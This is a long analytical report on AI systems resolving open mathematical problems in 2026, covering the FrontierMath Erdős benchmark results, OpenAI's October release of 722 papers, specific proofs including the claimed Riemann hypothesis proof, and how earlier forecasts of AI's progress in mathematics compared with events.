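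On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers that disprove the conjecture, with a Lean proof of the central result, as reported in 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026). Exotic spheres exist, so the doubt about the item was misplaced. If an AI had proved the conjecture instead, the verifier could not have recorded the result, and Epoch AI would have had to wait for mathematicians to accept the proof and then manually mark the problem as solved. Even when an object exists, an item may be unsolvable, because the only examples may be too large for a program to check.

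Litt concludes that nobody will ever know when Open Problems is saturated. Epoch AI could declare Tier 4 saturated once models had solved every problem, but ten problems left unsolved on Open Problems might be very hard or impossible.

### How Bloom chose the 68 conjectures

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary hugely in difficulty and many were obscure until the site publicised them. Quanta Magazine reports that he hoped modern methods would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. He chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős himself, from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty.

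Bloom acknowledges that the choice reflects his own taste. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new idea about such sets might settle several of these problems at once. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem accounts for three of the 68 conjectures, one for each possible answer.

Each agent had one $300 attempt at each conjecture and could work for up to 72 hours, with a computer algebra system and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. All five models had finished training before anyone solved any of the 68 problems, so their training data cannot have contained a full solution.

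GPT-6 Astra resolved Problem 74 for $218 and Problem 126 for $247. Problem 126 concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of *n* whole numbers. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. For a million numbers, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

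Adamczewski and Bloom left a third success out of the score because it cost too much. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software calculated its costs at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. The model's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. In one of these overlong runs, it disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, but at a real cost of $405.

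### Bad luck or out of reach?

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same model more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. These runs do not count towards the benchmark, but they help show why the other attempts failed.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
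| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

In the model from the section on what a solver gains from knowing that a solution exists, every problem within reach has the same chance *f* of success per attempt. These results show that *f* varies widely. GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time, but Problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts each. A single run can easily miss problems like the last two. Problems 1, 548 and 571 would also have cost too much for the official run, so the three extra solutions needed more money as well as more attempts.

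Most of the other 56 problems were out of GPT-6 Astra's reach on the budgets it had. Bad luck is a poor general explanation for its 172 failed attempts. With a 10 per cent chance on every attempt, the odds of it failing all 172 would have been less than one in 50 million. Even an average chance of 1.7 per cent would have produced at least one success about 95 per cent of the time.

A few of the 56 unsolved problems were probably not hopeless. A problem that the model solves one time in three will remain unsolved after three attempts 30 per cent of the time, so one or two problems like 548 may well be among the 56. Five problems with a 10 per cent chance each, tried three times apiece, would all remain unsolved about one time in five. Distinguishing such problems from hopeless ones would take many more attempts, which are expensive. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.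 The further attempts brought the total to more than $220,000, so each of the three extra solutions cost roughly $67,000.

Some problems that GPT-6 Astra failed on were soon solved. Epoch AI listed 17 problems as solved by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release that month. GPT-6 Astra had never solved 12 of them in Epoch AI's tests. At least five of those 12 belong to the group of 56, because only seven of the 63 problems it never solved lie outside that group. Repeated failure on these five or more problems had shown only that one model could not solve them under one set of conditions.

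Leech and colleagues put the compute behind each of OpenAI's published results at very roughly $100 to $1,000, close to what Epoch AI spent per attempt, so the budget per attempt was probably not the main difference. OpenAI could also publish a proof in prose, without a Lean version. And it tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, many of which cover only part of a problem or a special case. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 in total, not far from the $10,000 per solution in Epoch AI's official run.

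### The same models on Tier 4

The gap between problems with known answers and open problems is clearest when the same models attempt both. The Tier 4 scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 0% |

The best model on Tier 4 was also the only one to solve any of the Erdős conjectures. Scores of zero on 68 problems are normally weak evidence of a difference between models, since a model with a 3 per cent chance of solving each problem would score zero about one time in eight. But GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, and the other models failed on both, so its lead is probably real. The size of the Tier 4 scores did not predict the size of the Erdős scores. GPT-5.5 scored 75 per cent on Tier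 4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88, but both scored zero on the Erdős conjectures.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores are about 95 percentage points apart, and several explanations account for only a small part of that gap. Spending about eleven times as much raised its total only from two conjectures to five, or 7 per cent. The budget of $300 per conjecture was not small by the standards of known-answer tests. In the third round of First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). It spent about 80 times as much per problem on the Erdős conjectures and solved a far smaller share of them.

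Bloom could choose only problems that were still open, so earlier AI successes had also removed some of the easier candidates from the list. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. If Bloom had included five such problems and GPT-6 Astra had solved them all, its score would have been 7 out of 73, or just under 10 per cent. The effect would be much larger on a list drawn from the whole website, where most of AI's successes had been on minor problems.

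The effect of requiring Lean proofs is harder to estimate. Both conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved in the official run have elementary arguments, which are relatively easy to formalize. This is what one would expect if Lean had blocked solutions that needed heavier theory, but elementary arguments may also be the easiest to find. Yao and colleagues' OpenFrontiers test also required Lean proofs, and its best agent solved 7 of 40 problems that other solvers had already resolved. That agent was a different model working on different problems, so the comparison with First Proof's seven out of ten is loose, but the result shows that scores can be low even when every problem has a solution. Measuring Lean's share of the gap would require collecting prose proofs from GPT-6 Astra on the same 68 conjectures and having specialists mark them.

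Not knowing whether a problem can be solved at all matters little here, because a conjecture is impossible to resolve only if it is independent of the axioms. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem may be independent, but there is no particular reason to expect this of most of the others. The uncertainty matters more on Open Problems, where a sizeable share of the items may have no acceptable answer.

In its official run, GPT-6 Astra resolved only two of the 17 conjectures that had solutions by the end of October. The other 15 account for about 22 of the 95 points. GPT-6 Astra later resolved three of them, but only at a cost above $300, and people and other AI systems resolved the remaining 12. Some mixture of budget, luck, Lean and the model's strength must explain why it missed all 15 in the official run.

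The other 73 points or so come mostly from the 51 conjectures that nobody had resolved. The natural explanation is that these are harder. The Tier 4 setters wrote their problems in a few weeks each, while mathematicians have worked on most of the 68 Erdős conjectures for decades. But this explanation is partly an assumption, since the only evidence that the 51 are harder is that everyone has failed on them, and in August the same was true of the other 17.

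## The open problems AI solved in 2026

Most of the open problems that AI resolved in 2026 were not on any benchmark. The companies that ran the models chose which problems to try and which results to publish, and they did not always report how many problems they had tried.

### The release of 6 October

For its largest release, OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues treat each group as one problem. They report that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases.

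| What counts as a success | Results | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 2.0% |

If every result without a Lean proof turned out to be wrong, the overall rate would still be 3.9 per cent, provided that the formal statements match the original problems. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the roughly 216 results without Lean proofs are at greater risk of error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a warning from the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If a tenth of the results without Lean proofs were wrong, the overall rate would fall only to 8.8 per cent.

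OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

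The withdrawals show that mistakes in the release can spread, because some of the papers depend on others. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One paper in the release proves the same for solutions in fractions. Its 62-page argument relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. A mistake in either could therefore remove several successes from the count.

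Checking the proofs takes far longer than publishing them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first impressions, Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, thought that the papers varied wildly in quality and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that five weeks after the release, Kevin Buzzard wrote that people had not yet run the standard tests on many of the Lean proofs.

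The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and Wilton complains that the company did not explain its selection. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 per cent with a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without both lists, nobody can tell whether the October problems were harder or the earlier ones were chosen because they looked promising.

### Ten results in August

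On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten problems had been open for at least a decade, and that OpenAI released a complete Lean proof of each result and a 249-page collection of papers.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to solve "these problems" at roughly $2,000, which could be the total for all ten. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read it as the cost of each problem, and noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

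In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. He did not know how close the source was to OpenAI but found the figure plausible. It would mean a success rate of 2 per cent. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about $10,000, including the failures, on the lower reading of OpenAI's figure and about $100,000 on Willison's. A commenter on the post had heard that OpenAI was holding back other results, which would raise the success rate and lower the cost per result.

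Counting only results with complete Lean proofs, the rate roughly doubled, from 2 per cent in August to 3.9 per cent in October. The full October rate was 9.3 per cent, nearly five times the August rate, but it includes results without complete Lean proofs, which all ten August results had. Even the comparison of 2 and 3.9 per cent relies on a rumour and on two different lists of problems.

### What Tao asks companies to disclose

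Tao complained in August 2026 that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also said that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

For OpenAI's October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the number of attempts and the average computing used per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so human help with those proofs was slight. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, and its average excludes failed attempts. It acknowledged that its papers could cite earlier work better and promised to do so in future releases.

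Outsiders cannot fill the gaps by repeating the test, because OpenAI has not released the model. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but refused this request, arguing that it needs to evaluate its models to develop them.

Tao's complaint applies more strongly to some of the famous single results. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May came from a test that included other problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without saying how many.

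### Unit distances in the plane

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points with unit spacing has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2*n*.

In 1946 Erdős found that a grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1 if its spacing is smaller than 1. In a grid with spacing 1, two points are √65 apart if one is 8 steps across and 1 step up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up, because 8² + 1² and 7² + 4² both equal 65. In all, each point away from the edges has 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives nearly 8*n* pairs. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, which raises the count to nearly 16*n*. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give still more pairs, but they are so large that only enormous grids can use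 them, so the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed power greater than 1, the number of pairs stays below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough.

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more than *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs, for some fixed *δ* above zero and arbitrarily large *n*. It started from the link between grids and number theory. A grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*, and in this number system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The number 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in so many ways because both its prime factors, 5 and 13, split like this.

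The model replaced these numbers with much larger number systems, in which a prime can split into many more factors and so produce many more differences of length 1. To show that suitable systems exist, it used class field theory, a part of algebraic number theory, including results from the 1960s. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools, but most people who worked on the unit distance problem specialized in combinatorics and geometry.

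Timothy Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. In July 2025, Daniel Litt had doubted that Olympiad gold medals meant such results were near. He wrote that this was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself and not only as a sign of what was coming.

### A polynomial map with no inverse

In July, a single counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

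Mathematicians had already ruled out the simplest possible counterexamples. Stuart Wang proved in 1980 that none exists among maps made of polynomials of degree 2 or less, in any number of variables. For two variables, T. T. Moh ruled out every degree up to 100. A search among more complicated maps quickly becomes enormous, because the determinant is a long polynomial whose terms must all cancel except the constant.

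One can easily check a candidate counterexample by expanding the determinant to see that it is constant, then checking that the map sends two points to the same place. The counterexample that Levent Alpöge found with Claude passes this test, but it does not explain why the conjecture holds for two variables, if it does, or where the attempted proofs for three went wrong. Counterexamples like this suit AI well because the search can be long and the check is short, but they are a minority of AI's successes, making up 21 per cent of the results in OpenAI's October release.

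### Erdős Problem 1196

In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur with no advanced mathematical training, gave ChatGPT a problem about *primitive sets* and got a correct solution. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15, or the set of all primes.

Erdős gave each number *a* in a primitive set the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), where log is the natural logarithm, and proved in 1935 that the weights in any such set have a finite total. Problem 1196, from a 1968 paper by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, is to determine whether the largest possible total approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. The limit cannot be below 1, because the set of numbers with exactly *k* prime factors has a total that approaches 1 as *k* grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, had proved that the limit is at most about 1.4.

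The solution uses a textbook identity about prime factors and can be explained as a random walk. The walk starts at an enormous whole number, and each step divides the current number by a randomly chosen prime, or power of a prime, that divides it. The identity gives the probability of each choice. From 12, for example, the walk can divide by 2 or by 4, each with probability log 2 / log 12, or by 3 with probability log 3 / log 12. These probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

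Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once. It passes through a large number *a* with probability about 1/(*a* log *a*). The sum of these probabilities over a primitive set is therefore about the probability that the walk visits the set. That probability is at most 1, which gives the bound Erdős wanted.

Specialists had worked on this problem, so neglect alone does not explain why it was still open. They had all begun by translating it into a different form, which Tao judged to be a slight wrong turn. The model did not start that way. Price's inexperience did not matter, because the model supplied the idea and the argument was short enough for specialists to check quickly.

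### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The points where the zeta function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, which gets narrower higher up.

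One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. This means the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10²⁴, there are about 2 × 10²² primes, and the new bound allows an error of about 10²¹, while the full Riemann hypothesis would allow only about 10¹². Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result.

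This proof took more than the standard three hours. OpenAI stated that the proof did not come from its usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing. The paper is 199 pages long and comes with a Lean proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an error in translating the theorem into Lean is unlikely.

Mathematicians had long expected that a result like this would require new concepts, but *Quanta* reports that the proof uses none and instead reveals hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas were recent techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered. The paper does prove a new sieve, which is a method for estimating how many numbers remain when certain multiples are removed,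 but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So experts had misjudged how far existing techniques could go.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there is no paper; Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

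The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to the zeta function. The Lean community took a day to check the proof of the classical hypothesis and declared "full confidence" in that result, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

A person did much more here than in most of the October results. Torres repeats *Quanta*'s contrast between OpenAI's single prompts and the months that Alpöge, a professional number theorist, spent guiding Claude. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude begin in an easier setting, then moved the work to another in which two ideas looked likely to combine. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge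 considers decisive. The result is strong evidence of what an expert can do with a model, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, since nobody has published an attempt without the expert.

The mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), arguing that the complaint belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Borrowing an image from Litt, Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in a vast library and takes it off the shelf. When a reader objected that this made the discovery sound passive, Calegari agreed and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. Calegari concluded that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

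### Other results from the autumn

Several other problems fell in the same weeks, with varying amounts of human help.

| Date (2026) | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | How many colours the plane needs if points at distance 1 must differ | Five are not enough, which leaves six or seven |
| 6 October | The Unique Games Conjecture, about how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer | Resolved, along with the limits on approximation that follow from it |
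| 6 October | How many steps it takes to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices | About *n*^2.25 steps are enough |
| October | Whether quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object | It does |
| 20 November | Whether the equations for a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force | They can, by a proof that people can read |
| 4 December | The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | False |

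In a separate project, amateurs and mathematicians used AI to find all 25,000 cases of one "inverse Galois problem", which asks for polynomials with given symmetries (Chiou, *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem*).

### Neglected problems or hard ones?

At the start of 2026, one could reasonably believe that AI mainly solved problems few people had tried. The Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January were minor, and people had already published solutions to several others. In July, Epoch AI judged that Will Brian's problem was not notable enough for its list, which supported the same view.

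Later evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's model succeeded mainly on problems nobody cared about. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, it got results on 18 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent of the remaining 3,500. If it tried only some of the 500, the gap was wider. However, AI models compiled the ranking, and important problems are not always difficult, so the figures do not show that the model did better on harder problems.

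Xiaolei Wu wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that OpenAI's release settled almost all the major open problems in group theory, though the Whitehead conjecture remained open. Some colleagues in other fields still insisted that the solved problems were unimportant, a stage Wu had already passed. Wu had also tried many times to settle one of the group theory problems with ChatGPT and failed, perhaps for lack of the newest model or enough tokens. Neglect therefore cannot explain why OpenAI's model solved that problem.

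A narrower version of the claim is still plausible, because even a famous problem may have received decades of attention from people who shared the same training and tried the same methods. Few people who worked on unit distances knew class field theory well, and specialists in primitive sets all began with the same step. A language model trained on the whole literature is not limited in this way. Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two of OpenAI's October problems, which he thought could not be further apart, both used a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. If this explanation is right, the problems AI is most likely to solve next are those whose solutions combine subjects that few people know equally well, however famous the problems are. Nobody has tested this on a list of problems chosen in advance, and it is easy to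 find a neglected combination of fields after seeing the proof.

### Known techniques and new theory

Another common claim is that AI recombines known techniques without creating new theory. The results people have understood fit this claim well. Class field theory was decades old when the unit distance proof used it, the proof of Problem 1196 relied on a textbook identity, and the quasi-Riemann proof links methods that specialists already had. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to draw on existing theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Tao saw in it much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

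Mathematicians spend years restating important results in their natural form and fitting them into textbooks. In his essay, Tao argues that the success of AI tools depends on this work, which gives them theories to recombine. If he is right, AI should do best in mature fields and worst where the right definitions do not yet exist.

The claim that AI's proofs recombine existing ideas implies less about the limits of AI than it seems to. The claim was right in the quasi-Riemann case, but experts had believed that existing ideas were not enough to prove the result. A forecaster who accepted both the claim and the experts' belief would have wrongly concluded that AI could not prove it. Many celebrated human proofs also combine earlier work in a new way, so recombination alone does not distinguish AI's proofs from people's.

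The Riemann proof is also too poorly understood to count as firm evidence for either side. It may contain definitions that number theorists will teach as a new theory, or it may be an extremely long combination of existing definitions. Lean can confirm that each definition makes sense and that each step follows, but it cannot show which definitions contain new ideas and which are bookkeeping. Torres reports that computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years.

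Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, has proposed the Ramanujan conjecture as a test. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan studied a sequence of whole numbers that begins 1, −24, 252, −1472, 4830. He conjectured that for every prime *p* the *p*th number, ignoring its sign, is at most 2*p*^(11/2). For *p* = 3 the limit is about 842, and the third number is 252. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 using a theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed to study the solutions of polynomial equations. That theory did not exist in 1916, so the conjecture is a clear example of a problem that people solved by first creating new theory.

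A model trained on today's literature would know Deligne's proof, so asking it to prove the original conjecture would test only recall. A fair test would use a model trained only on mathematics from before Grothendieck's work and see whether it invented something equivalent. This would be difficult because far less text survives from before 1950, and a model trained on so little might fail for lack of general ability. Using more general forms of the conjecture, which remained unproved for decades after Deligne's proof, would avoid testing recall. But a model could prove those by combining known techniques in another unexpected way, as happened with quasi-Riemann, and experts would have to read the proof to find out.

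### Finding the right statement

Litt has argued that finding the right statement is often harder than proving it, and Nicholas Williams wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Deligne's proof, for example, settled the last of a set of conjectures that André Weil had published in 1949. Mathematicians developed much of the necessary theory in order to prove these conjectures, and they knew from Weil's statements what the theory had to achieve.

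The problems in this section had already been stated, sometimes more than a century earlier. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were all existing open problems, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The models still had to find intermediate results, such as the new sieve in the quasi-Riemann paper, and a long proof may need thousands of them. But a known goal helps in choosing lemmas, because a lemma is useful if it brings the goal closer. Someone proposing a new conjecture or definition has no such check and may wait years to learn whether it is useful. Neither the 9.3 per cent success rate nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis measures how well AI can propose conjectures or definitions.

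## Forecasts made from contest results, and how they fared

Before 2026, several groups of people forecast when AI would master mathematics contests and when it would solve open problems. Most forecasters expected AI to master the contests first, which was roughly right. They also expected the gap between the two to last years or decades, but it lasted months.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and 352 replied. One task was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students in the United States and Canada. Another was to routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The median answers were 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for the theorems, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

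AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each respondent estimated dates for only four tasks, so about 250 people considered each one. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave the Putnam task an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by 2033 at the latest. Publishable theorems reached an even chance after 22 years, in 2045. A third task, solving one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems "without more input from humans", reached an even chance after 27 years, in 2050, at least 17 years later than the Putnam task.

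In September 2026, OpenAI gave its model all the open prize problems and got a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which comes close to the third task as worded. If that counts, the researchers' forecasts were 24 years too late for unsolved problems and at most eight years too late for contests.

They also expected AI to produce publishable theorems five years before it solved a famous problem. AI solved famous problems first, probably because the theorem task included "generating the theorems to prove". People had already stated the famous problems, but nobody has shown that AI can routinely choose good theorems of its own.

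Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied, and the format of the questions affected their answers. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI in general 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. A distortion that large could not explain the forecast's error, because halving the 27-year estimate would still have pointed to about 2037.

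### An extrapolation from two points

In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He recalls that listeners took this for a joke, since Szegedy had only two data points, but now thinks the estimate was conservative.

By the end of 2026 Szegedy's forecast looked good, though whether it had already come true depends on which test is used. AI had a part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, but GPT-6 Astra resolved only two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, suggested that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026, *ICM 2026*). His timing fits Szegedy's date.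 In 1957 Simon and Newell had also extrapolated from a few recent successes, and their forecast came true about thirty years late, so one good forecast is little reason to trust the method.

### Bets on the Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about AI's chances at the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Yudkowsky won the bet, as Christiano confirmed, but both had thought gold unlikely.

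Christiano put only 4 per cent on AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests, and no AI did. His rule usually counted Problem 6 as the hardest, but switched to Problem 3 if that was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but failed on Problem 3. In 2025 no system solved Problem 6. Christiano had considered a gold medal more likely because it depends on whether the other problems happen to suit a machine, and AI would get four chances.

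He also wrote down in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40 per cent. He made no prediction about open problems in mathematics.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance of gold if Google DeepMind released a result for it. It put the chance that a language model would solve three problems at 60 per cent. Google DeepMind's gold came from a language model instead, and two language models solved five problems each.

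Other people bet money, and in the comments on one such wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter argued that research problems are often easier than the harder Olympiad ones. This fairly described the first open problems that AI solved. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, Daniel Litt placed them at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem.

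### Prediction sites

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has run several questions on the Millennium problems. One of them, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 87 forecasters put the probability at 0.1 per cent, and it did not happen.

Metaculus' longer-range forecasts did worse. At some point before June 2026, and probably before the 2025 Olympiad, its *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score* showed medians of October 2026 for Olympiad gold, August 2027 for a perfect Putnam score, and July 2031 for AI solving a Millennium problem, four years and nine months after the Olympiad date.

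A stricter question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Around the end of 2024, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had 14 forecasters, with a median date of December 2033 and a 39 per cent chance of success before 2030. By August 2025, Metaculus reported a median of August 2035 and a 27 per cent chance before 2030. In November 2025, four months after Olympiad gold, isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), another Metaculus page, gave the question's median as June 2035. With so few forecasters, one or two newcomers could have caused these changes, but there is no sign that the gold medal brought the date forward. The same page gave a median of September 2031 for anyone, human or machine, solving the next Millennium problem.

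These forecasters may do better under the exact rules. Journals can take years to referee a long proof. Levent Alpöge also guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may never count as Claude's independent work.

In July 2025, Manifold, where users trade on questions with play money, had two markets on when AI would solve a Millennium problem. A week before the gold medals, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31 per cent chance to the years 2025–2029. The other, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave the same years 55 per cent. Each had about fifty traders, so the markets are a rough guide to informed opinion.

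### Forecasts of FrontierMath scores

Forecasts of scores on problems with known answers were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7 per cent. Those forecasters knew that OpenAI had just announced 24 per cent for o3. Forecasts made before that announcement were too low. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, models passed their median for the end of 2025 a year early.

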